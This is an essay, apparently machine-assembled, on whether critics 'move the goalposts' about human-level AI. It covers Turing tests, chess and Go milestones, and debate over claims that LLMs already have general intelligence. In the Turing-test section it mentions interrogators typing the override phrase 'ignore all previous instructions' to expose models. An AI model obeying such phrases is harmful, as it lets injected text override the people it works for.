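# Moving the Goalposts in Debates about Human-Level AI

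## What it means to move the goalposts

Moving the goalposts means changing what counts as success after someone has met the earlier standard. In debates about artificial intelligence, the complaint is usually that people say only a human-level mind could do a task, then say the task never needed such a mind once a machine does it. A recent case concerns the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of conversations when the model was instructed to play a particular character. Few observers concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, had arrived. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We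 Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the result "barely made the news".

GPT-4.5 is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then, usually, to answer questions, reason and use tools. Researchers mostly compare such systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is nearly always a proxy, a measurable substitute for the ability people care about, as a driving test is for years of safe driving. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) describes how researchers treat success on these fixed tasks as progress toward an underlying trait, intelligence, but never quite count any amount of success as reaching it.

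### How a Turing test works

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the 1950 article in which Alan Turing introduced the test, begins with a parlour game. An interrogator puts questions to a man and a woman who sit apart, reads their typewritten answers and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The questions can cover almost anything, and his examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum, which the machine gets wrong by a hundred after a pause of about thirty seconds. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but later in the article he explains that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

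Modern versions usually drop the man and the woman. In the three-party version, which Jones and Bergen used, an interrogator types to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decides which is the person. In the two-party version, the interrogator talks to only one of them and decides whether it is human. The three-party version is probably harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare its answers with a real person's instead of with a general idea of how people write.

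### The inference in dispute

The argument from a passed test to general intelligence has two steps. Call the test T.

1. Only a system with general intelligence could pass T.
2. This system passed T.

If a system passes a test that only a system with general intelligence could pass, then it has general intelligence. So anyone who accepts that the system passed but denies that it has general intelligence must give up the claim that only general intelligence could pass.

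A critic can instead dispute that a machine really passed. In *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Gonçalves (2025) reads Turing as excluding any machine engineered specifically to pass. A critic could raise this objection to GPT-4.5, which played a scripted character, though Gonçalves himself accepts that LLMs now enable machines to pass. Others accept that models have passed but deny the conclusion that was supposed to follow. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in emergencies, accepts that models passed the Turing test "with flying colors" but lists superhuman intelligence among the misconceptions about them.

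Turing held that a machine that played the imitation game well should count as thinking, though he allowed that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person and so fail. An essay in The New Atlantis objects that he never argued for this, and merely implied that the only way to imitate a person successfully is to think like one. Following the philosopher Ned Block, *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues more generally that a benchmark can show that a system produces correct answers, but not whether general intelligence produced them. Marvin Minsky's early definition of AI, quoted in *On the Measure of a Model*, makes this distinction easy to miss. He defined AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence "if done by people", but the same things may not require intelligence when a machine does them.

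The "only" claim also comes in degrees, which greatly affect how much a pass should change someone's mind. Suppose someone gives a system a 10% chance of having general intelligence before the test, and is sure that any system that has it would pass. If a system without general intelligence would pass one time in a hundred, a pass should raise the 10% to about 92%. If a system without it would pass half the time, a pass should raise the 10% to only about 18%. A person who dismisses a pass is in effect assuming something like the one-in-two rate, and the dispute is over why they assume it. They may have learned that the machine could pass in a way nobody had thought of, or they may have adopted that rate because they disliked the conclusion.

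Dates sometimes help to separate honest learning from evasion. Jones and Bergen do not believe that only general intelligence could pass the Turing test. They call it a test of humanlikeness and write that no single test of intelligence could be decisive. They cannot have invented this doubt to escape the 2025 result, because *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) had already mentioned the test's "known limitations as a test of intelligence" two years earlier, when GPT-4 was still falling short of the human score. Probably few of the people who shrugged at the 2025 result had put their doubts in writing beforehand.

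### Four changes that share a name

People use the phrase "moving the goalposts" for at least four different things, and a defence of one may be no defence of another.

The plainest way to move the goalposts is to replace the test, often for good reasons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that benchmarks can reach saturation within months of release, meaning that the best systems all score too high for the benchmark to separate them. High scores may also reflect answers that leaked into the training data, or developers' efforts to do well on that particular benchmark. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that the researcher François Chollet designed in 2019 to resist memorisation, had reached its second version by 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the ARC-AGI competition, treats replacement as the method. The designers keep making tasks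 that are easy for people and hard for AI, and try to drive the gap between the two toward zero. While a gap remains, the report concludes, "we have not yet achieved AGI". The designers state this policy openly, so it is hard to call it evasive, but it does mean that a high score on any one version does little to settle whether AI has reached AGI.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) looks more suspicious at first. It appeared shortly after OpenAI's o3 model had done well on ARC-AGI, declared in its subtitle that o3 is not AGI, and proposed a different benchmark, in which a system would face any type of goal in any type of world and never meet the same world twice. The timing is a reason to examine its criticisms of ARC-AGI closely, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

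Someone can also keep the test and raise the pass mark. The Turing test never had an agreed pass mark. Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, and later readers have sometimes used this as a threshold. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 study, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games. That was well above the 30% implied by Turing's figure, but they judged it short of the 66% that human participants reached. A year later Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, reported 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people, and called the result a pass because interrogators did no better than chance. GPT-4's score had risen by only about four points, and the verdict changed because the threshold had dropped from the human rate to chance. The later experiment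 was also randomised and controlled, so its numbers deserve more trust, but that has no bearing on where the threshold should be.

Changing the definition of the target moves the goalposts by altering what a pass is supposed to establish, even though the test and its pass mark stay the same. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) lists several definitions of intelligence: for Chollet, the ability to generalise and acquire new skills; for Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the ability to satisfy goals in a wide range of environments; and for Pei Wang, adaptation with limited resources. OpenAI's charter, which Scientific American quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Five minutes of convincing small talk does not obviously satisfy any of these definitions. Someone who switches between them after the test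 can reach almost any conclusion they like.

The goalposts can also move when the standard of comparison changes. "Human-level" can mean the level of an average adult, a trained expert or the best person alive, and people can shift from one to the next during a debate without saying so. Scientific American describes this shift with some irony: once the idea of AGI took hold, it was no longer enough for machines to beat people at chess or Go, and they also had to do doctoral mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make fortunes on the stock market. Hardly any human could meet that standard. Changing the judge can also change how hard the test is. Turing specified an average interrogator, and Gonçalves suggests that he did so partly because he expected experts to explain away the machine's intelligence. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology as interrogators in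 future tests, to find out whether anyone can still reliably tell the difference. That experiment is reasonable, but it would also make the test harder.

Each of these changes can lower the bar as easily as raise it, and the 2024 verdict on GPT-4 is a small example of lowering it. Bigger examples are likely where money depends on whether a system is called AGI. Scientific American reports that, under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft keeps the right to use OpenAI's technology first in products until OpenAI announces that it has reached AGI, which an expert panel would have to verify. *LLMs in the Real World* describes a more everyday risk, that sellers will market models to consumers as having or approaching AGI and buyers will then trust a translation system with a language it handles badly.

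### Where the complaint comes from

The suspicion that critics of thinking machines move the goalposts is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Gonçalves recounts that Turing was at first content to use chess as a test bed. In the second half of 1949, the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi objected that chess was unimpressive because it was rule-bound, and that the real hallmark of thinking was language. Turing proposed the imitation game as a concession to them, so on this account the Turing test itself resulted from moving the goalposts.

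In the 1950 article Turing also answered objections that grant machines everything mentioned so far but add that "you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. He wrote that critics usually offered no support for these claims, and guessed that they were generalising from the ugly, single-purpose machines they had seen. He came closer to the modern complaint when he wrote that describing how a machine could do X makes little impression, because people think the method, being mechanical, is "really rather base". He also saw a motive in people's wish to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, which he thought was especially strong in intellectuals because they value thinking more than others do. He recommended consolation rather than refutation for the objection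 that rests on this wish.

Turing made a similar observation, without the teasing, in a 1948 report that Gonçalves quotes. He wrote that whether we regard behaviour as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself, and that a person who has found out the rules of its behaviour may see no intelligence where another person does. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who later wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, described the same pattern as a sceptic in a 1962 article about a program for the board game gomoku. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) discusses the article, in which he wrote that the observer sooner or later pronounces the supposedly intelligent behaviour "merely mechanical". Weizenbaum concluded that whoever writes such a program is out to fool people, and that one can measure the programmer's success by multiplying the percentage of observers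 fooled by the time they took to catch on. He thus used the observer's change of mind against the program, whereas Turing had treated it as telling us a good deal about the observer.

The best-known version of the complaint comes from Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked at the PARC laboratory in California. In *CV*, a page on his website, he says that his words, in about 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", and corrects the usual misquotation, that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. The misquotation is a joke about a research field that loses credit for its successes. Tesler was describing people who define humanity partly by its intelligence and therefore conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. Others later named this tendency the AI effect, which Gonçalves defines as the tendency to assume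 that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, and to reclassify the task once a machine succeeds. He pairs it with the opposite error, the ELIZA effect, in which people imagine a mind behind a simple program.

Two later writers often cited for the AI effect were making somewhat different points. In *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of the field, Pamela McCorduck discussed the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued that there were things computers could not do. She noted that a computer beat him at chess and that his demands "continue to be met", then added in brackets, "Or do they?" She presented Dreyfus as someone committed to a view who found only what he expected to find, and said the same of the scientists committed to the opposite view.

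In MIT Technology Review's *Lord of the Robots* (2002), Rodney Brooks, then director of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called it a "stupid myth" that AI had failed. AI systems were tuning fuel injection in cars and assigning gates at airports, he said, but "people just don't notice it." This can happen without anyone redefining intelligence, because people come to see working software as just part of the car. In the same interview, Brooks gave his own example of something AI could not do. No vision system could look at a scene and recognise a cell phone, a small clock and a piece of sushi, and he thought solving the problem would take an Einstein, or three. By 2015, according to Scientific American, a vision model was classifying objects better than the estimated human level.

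## Milestones that were passed and what was said afterwards

### Chess

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, expected in the 1950s that whoever built a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect. This made more sense then than it does now, because nobody thought a machine could win by checking every possibility. According to Dr. Dobb's, the mathematician Claude Shannon calculated that perfect play by exhaustive search would mean examining more games than there are atoms in the known universe. According to the Computer History Museum, Shannon thought a program could instead use human knowledge of the game to discard most lines of play early, while Newell and Simon proposed heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use and that usually work. With Shaw, they wrote a program in 1959 that aimed to imitate how grandmasters play.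 If a machine had to think like a grandmaster to beat one, beating one would be good evidence that it could think.

Other researchers thought chess could show less about intelligence. Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a passage in which John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", repeats the Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess is "the Drosophila of AI". Drosophila is the fruit fly that geneticists breed to study inheritance, so on this view chess was a convenient subject for experiments. McCarthy added that chess requires certain intellectual mechanisms and not others. Anyone who believed this before a machine became champion could consistently say afterwards that the win showed little about the machine's general intelligence.

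In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that only a program with general intelligence would be able to beat anyone at chess. The computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter wrote that some programs might one day beat anyone, but "they will not be exclusively chess programs". They might even turn down a game because they were bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

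IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching on a scale that the early researchers had thought impossible. It used a form of minimax, which Shannon had been among the first to apply to chess. The program examines its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It scores the positions at the end of each line, then picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent always replies as well as possible. Purpose-built chips let Deep Blue examine roughly 200 million positions a second. The search still had to stop well before the end of most games, so Deep Blue relied on scoring rules that its engineers had tuned with human chess knowledge.

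Davis was writing after Kasparov won an earlier match in February 1996. He already counted Hofstadter's prediction as disproved, because Deep Blue could beat almost anyone but could not answer a beginner's question, such as whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. But he also argued that in a deeper sense the match proved Hofstadter "profoundly right". Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, working out where the program was weak and exploiting it, and this power of abstraction was what Hofstadter's book was about. Davis added that the essential point would remain even if a later program won, as one did fifteen months later. That claim weakens his argument, because Kasparov's victory can't be much evidence for the point if a defeat would not have been evidence against it.

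After Deep Blue won the opening game of the 1996 match, Hofstadter called the win "a watershed event" but denied that it had to do with computers becoming intelligent. He was blunter in a profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*: "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He thought the program revealed nothing about how people play. By his account, he had wanted AI to explain human thought since he entered the field, so he did not invent this standard to dismiss Deep Blue.

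Hofstadter abandoned his 1979 prediction that chess would require general intelligence, and it is hard to see what else he could have done. Engineers had built Deep Blue to play one game, so nobody could seriously maintain that it had general intelligence. He should then have been less confident in similar claims about other tasks.

*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a post with excerpts from a 2023 interview, includes his list of things that computers "shouldn't be able to do" but had begun to do. The list starts with Deep Blue and continues with Go, translation, intelligible answers to difficult questions, and even poetry. Hofstadter had thought that a machine anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. Now he thought that machines might overtake people in 5 years, or 20, or at some time he could not guess, though they still made too many mistakes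 to count as more intelligent than us. He had also never expected deep thinking from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and said this showed that he was naive.

According to the post, Hofstadter had been expressing such alarm in private since at least 2014, though in public he had also energetically criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3, two language models that preceded ChatGPT. So for some years, anyone who read only his public statements would have misjudged how far his views had changed.

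Hofstadter's change of mind in 2023 was the opposite of the AI effect, because he came to think more highly of the machines rather than less of the tasks. He knew about the effect. His book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* quotes a version of Tesler's remark, and Scientific American credits him with the argument that people downgrade a task to mere mechanism whenever a machine masters it.

### Go

After chess, attention turned to Go. It offers far more moves per turn than chess, and it is hard to write rules that score an unfinished position, so a search like Deep Blue's works badly. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go enthusiast, guessed that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat people at Go. Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, expected to win his March 2016 match against AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, by 5–0 or 4–1.

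AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. DeepMind had trained neural networks on games between strong human players and then on games that the program played against itself. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning, so the program could search a small number of good sequences of moves without hand-written scoring rules. Lee said during the match that he had misjudged the program.

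Hut and Lee were wrong about how hard Go would be for a machine, but in these predictions they did not claim that winning would take general intelligence. People easily confuse the two kinds of claim. Someone who wrongly predicts "not for a hundred years" has made a bad forecast, but they have moved the goalposts only if they had also said what a win would prove.

Accounts of how opinion changed after Go tend to leave out who, if anyone, had said that beating people at the game would be enough to show human-level intelligence. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review of research comparing brains with artificial neural networks, describes questions of human similarity as having "shifted smoothly" once machines reached human performance in games and several other domains. Scientific American complains that beating people at Go stopped being enough, but names nobody who had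 said it would be.

### The Turing test

Turing's forecast that interrogators would identify the machine no more than 70% of the time came true about 25 years late. He also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, but people who do so today can still expect disagreement.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) is the peer-reviewed version of a 2025 study by the same authors, with a longer experiment added. The original study had 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human "witness" whom the interrogator had to tell from the machine. Messages could be up to 300 characters long. Across 1,023 games, the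 median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

Some models got only the rules, recent news and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got a persona: a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The software delayed each reply according to its length, so that speed would not reveal the machine. ELIZA, which follows simple rules written in the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators were paying attention. The percentages below are the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

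| Machine witness | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, short instruction | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, short instruction | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, short instruction | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

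The three-party design settles what the pass mark should be, which had been a problem in Jones and Bergen's earlier studies. Because a person loses every game the machine wins, a machine that wins half its games has matched both chance and the people it played against.

The persona made a large difference. Benjamin Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, suggested that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so. That is a real limitation, though the same model that lost to humans with one set of instructions beat them with another.

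Jones and Bergen met most of Turing's stated conditions: typed text, five minutes and ordinary interrogators. Turing did not otherwise specify who the participants should be or what should motivate them, and in places he seems to have wanted both the man and the machine to pretend to be a woman. Jones and Bergen's pass mark was much stricter than Turing's forecast. If fooling the interrogator 30% of the time were enough, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa would have passed on the short instruction alone, with overall rates of 36% and 38%. ELIZA would have missed by less than three percentage points among the Prolific participants, which is a good reason not to use Turing's figure as a pass mark.

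Turing imagined interrogators asking for sonnets, sums and chess moves, but in the study they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something bizarre or typed a phrase such as "ignore all previous instructions". Some of their most accurate verdicts came when they judged a witness to be human because it did not know something. Interrogators may now identify a machine because it can answer a hard question, rather than because it fails to, as might have happened in 1950.

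Jones and Bergen suggest that people have come to see social intelligence as the hardest human quality to imitate, because computers already do so well at logic and arithmetic. If they are right, the AI effect has changed what interrogators look for in the Turing test, even though its rules have stayed much the same since 1950.

Press reaction was cooler. BGR's *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* called the test "somewhat antiquated" and suggested that the result might depend more on conversational style than on general intelligence. Jones and Bergen reply that style can't be the whole explanation, because the model had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. But they also concede, more importantly I think, that the people might have done as well if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

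### Longer and stricter tests

A common objection is that five minutes is too short. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) criticise Jones and Bergen for this time limit, for having the same people switch between roles, for offering no bonus for correct answers and for not checking that participants understood the task. They compared a two-minute test, in which each person talked only to an AI, with a five-minute test, in which the interrogator talked to an AI and a person at once. In the five-minute test, the two humans worked together to expose the AI. Both had to pass a short quiz first, and each earned an extra 50 cents if the interrogator answered correctly. When the model had a persona, interrogators identified it 44% of the time in the two-minute test and 71% in the five-minute test. Without a persona, they identified it 68% and 93% of the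 time.

These results show that the set-up matters but not which part of it, because Rahimov and colleagues changed the time, the format, the incentives and the quiz all at once. They had only 29 to 41 conversations in each condition, and their model had one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), compared with 405 billion for the LLaMa model that Jones and Bergen tested. Even so, interrogators identified the small model with a persona in 22 of 31 conversations, only one more than Turing's 70% figure allows.

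Rahimov and colleagues also report an experiment by Temtsin and others with no time limit, in which interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. They attribute this to the longer conversations. Jones and Bergen's second experiment casts doubt on that explanation, at least for newer models with a persona. They ran 396 games of exactly 15 minutes with 205 Prolific participants, who exchanged nearly three times as many messages as before. GPT-5 and LLaMa still won more than half their games, though only GPT-5's win rate was significantly above chance, and only barely. ELIZA did worse than before, so the interrogators were still trying.

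None of these studies recruited experts as judges. Jones and Bergen still leave that to future work, along with conversations of an hour or more. Rahimov and colleagues recommend experienced evaluators but hired theirs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

Some evidence suggests that a better judge could tell AI answers from human ones more reliably than people do. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) asked people and GPT models to explain short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. They then showed judges one human answer and one AI answer and asked which was which. These were single written answers, so the judges could not ask follow-up questions. The more than 3,800 human judges beat chance against both GPT-4 and GPT-5, but did much worse against GPT-5. On a scale where zero means guessing, their score fell from 1.36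 to 0.77 for spotting the AI's answer and from 1.10 to 0.27 for spotting the human's. When GPT-5 acted as the judge, it scored about 2 on both tasks.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model on features such as length, typing errors and punctuation. It identified the source about 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5, so the text still contained differences, most of which people were missing. Whether a machine is "indistinguishable" from a person therefore depends heavily on who is judging, and a critic could turn the same machine's pass into a fail by replacing the average interrogator with a trained one. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 AI systems with people on six tasks, including conversation and image captioning, using both human and AI judges, and found that the gap was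 closing.

### Who changed their mind

The Scientific American article opens with a claim by the author's friend that people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike, perhaps superhuman. He may be right, but he is comparing the public in two different decades, and a group's standard can rise even when nobody in it changes their mind.

Suppose that in 1980 there were a hundred sceptics. Forty said they would be convinced by a machine that could beat a chess champion, thirty by one that could beat a Go champion, and thirty by one that could pass for human in conversation. All of them keep their word. After a machine beats the chess champion in 1997, a journalist who interviews the remaining sceptics hears only about Go and conversation. After a machine beats a Go champion in 2016, the journalist hears only about conversation. The group's standard has risen twice, although no sceptic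 changed their own. Real sceptics don't divide so neatly, but the same selection effect occurs whenever people who concede stop being quoted.

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block are the clearest cases of critics who did not move the goalposts. Searle argued in 1980 that a person could follow rules for answering questions in Chinese, and give convincing answers, without understanding any Chinese. In 1981 Block objected that a machine could in principle pass the Turing test by looking up stored replies. Jones and Bergen cite both. Either philosopher could have accepted the GPT-4.5 result without changing his view, because he had said more than forty years earlier that a convincing conversation would not be enough. It is harder to defend someone who first took up Searle's argument the week after the result against the charge of moving the goalposts.

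Hofstadter changed his standard for chess. He had claimed in print that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone. In February 1996, when a narrow program had won a single game against Kasparov, he was already denying that the win had to do with computers becoming intelligent, and he later responded to Deep Blue's very good chess with "so what?" Jones and Bergen lowered their pass mark for the Turing test between 2023 and 2024, from the human score to chance. It is harder to name anyone who similarly claimed in advance that passing the Turing test would require general intelligence and then withdrew the claim once GPT-4.5 had passed.

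Rahimov and colleagues have put in writing that an AI would provide robust evidence of human-level intelligence, at least in the virtual world, if people consistently could not tell it from a human across long, varied and complex interactions. Others can hold them to that statement. However, they also want the test to keep adapting as AI advances, and they do not say how long, varied or complex the interactions would have to be.

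## The case that sceptics keep retreating

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment article in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks answered yes. All four are at UC San Diego. Chen is a philosopher, Belkin is a machine-learning researcher, Bergen is a linguist, and Danks works on data science, philosophy and policy. They argue that if individual people have general intelligence, current LLMs do too, and that many objections rest on requirements that nobody applies to people. The philosophy news site Daily Nous quoted the essay in a post titled *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and commenters there made some of the sharper criticisms of it.

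Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, had made a similar claim in 2023 in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared that year's language models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though every later computer is better. They admitted that the models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. But the models could also attempt tasks that nobody had trained them to do, and the two thought this was the property that mattered. They attributed the reluctance to call these models AGI to healthy doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories, attachment to human uniqueness and worry about the economic consequences. Attachment to human uniqueness and economic worry might explain why someone rejects the claim, but they are no reason to think it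 false.

### General intelligence without a decisive test

Chen and colleagues begin with a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and refine it with examples. People clearly have general intelligence, while a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, although it is better at sums than any person. The calculator lacks breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. A system also needs depth, meaning strong performance within those areas. Breadth and depth both come in degrees. Children, average adults and Einstein all have general intelligence, at different levels and with different strengths, so they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

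According to UC San Diego's Erika Johnson, they also say that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like way of working or abilities beyond those of people. This rules out some common demands, such as skill at number theory, which most people lack.

If there is no exact threshold, though, it is hard to accuse anyone of moving it. A critic who thinks that LLMs fall a little short may draw a vague boundary in a slightly different place. The essay's complaint about unequal treatment is therefore stronger, because we can check it without knowing where the boundary lies.

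The philosopher Edward Feser, in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), thinks that the definition can't support the conclusion. He points out that if "cognitive" tasks are tasks that require intelligence, the definition is circular. He also compares it to defining gold as a yellow metal, which would include pyrite. People recognised gold long before they could define it chemically, so Chen and colleagues are entitled to start from clear examples. But examples help least when something new resembles them on the surface, and critics say this is true of LLMs.

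*Turing cycles*, a blog post, objects that the essay slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term often used interchangeably with superintelligence. Someone could accept nearly all the essay's claims about current models and still refuse to call them AGI for that reason.

### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

We judge whether other people understand by watching what they do, talking to them and seeing how they solve problems, not by looking inside their heads. Chen and colleagues say that we should judge machines in the same way. This reasoning is called inference to the best explanation, which means comparing the hypotheses that could account for the evidence and accepting the one that accounts for it best.

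Suppose a new colleague correctly answers a question about contract law. She may have memorised the answer. Then she handles the follow-up questions, finds a mistake in a spreadsheet and explains why a joke is funny. Memory could explain all of this only if she happened to have memorised something different for each task. General intelligence would account for every case, so it soon becomes the better explanation.

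How quickly such evidence should add up depends on whether the tests are independent. As in the earlier example, one pass on a test that systems without general intelligence pass half the time raises a 10% chance to only about 18%. Three such passes raise it to about 47%, and seven to about 93%, as long as passing one test doesn't make a system without general intelligence more likely to pass the next. If a single other cause would produce all seven passes together, they raise the chance to only about 18%, the same as one pass. A second reason breadth matters to the argument is that a single alternative explanation is less likely to account for success on many different tasks.

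Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that engineers built LLMs to produce language that looks like the product of thought, so treating that look as evidence of thought is circular. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues similarly at Daily Nous that how a system came about is part of the evidence. Salvaggio's objection is strong when applied to pleasant conversation, which only has to sound right, but weaker when applied to computer programs, which have to run. He concedes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

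Feser denies that there is any inference to make. We know that the magicians Penn and Teller use sleight of hand, so we don't consider real magic as a rival explanation, however good the trick. In his view, we know just as well that computers process symbols without understanding their meaning. Agüera y Arcas has reached the opposite conclusion, also without relying much on test results. According to Poggio Lab, he holds that intelligence is prediction, whatever the predictor is made of, and that LLMs are therefore really intelligent.

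It would be unfair to accuse Feser of moving the goalposts, because on his view no performance would ever have been enough to show intelligence. A reader of his blog asked whether there is anything in particular that computers will never be able to do because they lack intelligence. If there isn't, his disagreement with Chen and colleagues is about something no test could detect.

### Three tiers of evidence

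Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, each more demanding than the last. Johnson describes them as follows.

| Tier | What a system has to do |
|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
| Expert | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs |

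In February 2026 they judged that the leading LLMs met the first two tiers. They do not think general intelligence requires the third, since few people ever make a revolutionary discovery. They also point out that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the second tier, which includes feats such as winning an olympiad medal. Johnson reports that they blame some of the excessive demands on the commercial expectations of industry leaders, who ask for perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries because these would be profitable.

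The comparison with the neighbour is imperfect because the same exam result can be better evidence about a person than about a machine. When someone passes a well-constructed medical exam, we assume that they can also handle related questions and have the broad abilities that people generally have. Developers, however, often tune a model narrowly to the kinds of question on the test. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledge this difference and accept that models able to pass such exams were not fully qualified doctors. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a rebuttal in Nature. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus says that claims like the essay's confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility.

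A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, thought that Chen and colleagues had favoured the machines. They excuse LLMs from matching specialists in every field because no person could, but the commenter objects that no person has an LLM's memory, data or energy supply either. The commenter would compare a machine only with a human who had the same energy and space, and likens the essay's method to firing a projectile from a cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. Examiners make a similar demand of people when they ban calculators, but they don't ask how much energy a candidate's brain used, so the commenter's full standard would be new.

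### Would we ask this of a person?

Researchers had described this kind of double standard before the Nature essay. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner called "anthropofabulation", the tendency to judge non-humans against an inflated picture of human competence. For example, a researcher might dismiss a person's grammatical mistake as a slip but treat a model's mistake as proof that it hasn't learned the grammar. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) suggests that researchers adopt this bias because they reasonably want to avoid the opposite mistake of crediting models with human abilities on too little evidence.

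The way researchers run a test can also hide what a machine can do. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites work by Hu and Frank, who found that incidental demands of a task can mask a model's abilities, and by Lampinen on the need to match the conditions for people and models. In a 2024 reply cited in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), however, Leivada, Günther and Dentella argued that applying different standards to people and LLMs overestimates AI performance.

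Asking whether we would demand the same of a person is a good check on these biases, but it has a weakness. Employers don't test whether applicants can remember yesterday, because nearly everyone can, but they would care a great deal if an applicant couldn't. So we may not demand something of people because it is unimportant, or only because we can rely on them to have it. Chen and colleagues' replies to objections are more convincing where they can rule out the second explanation.

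#### Embodiment

Some critics say that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues reply that we would credit intelligence to a disembodied alien that talked to us by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. They add that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that nobody thought less of his intellect. They call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias.

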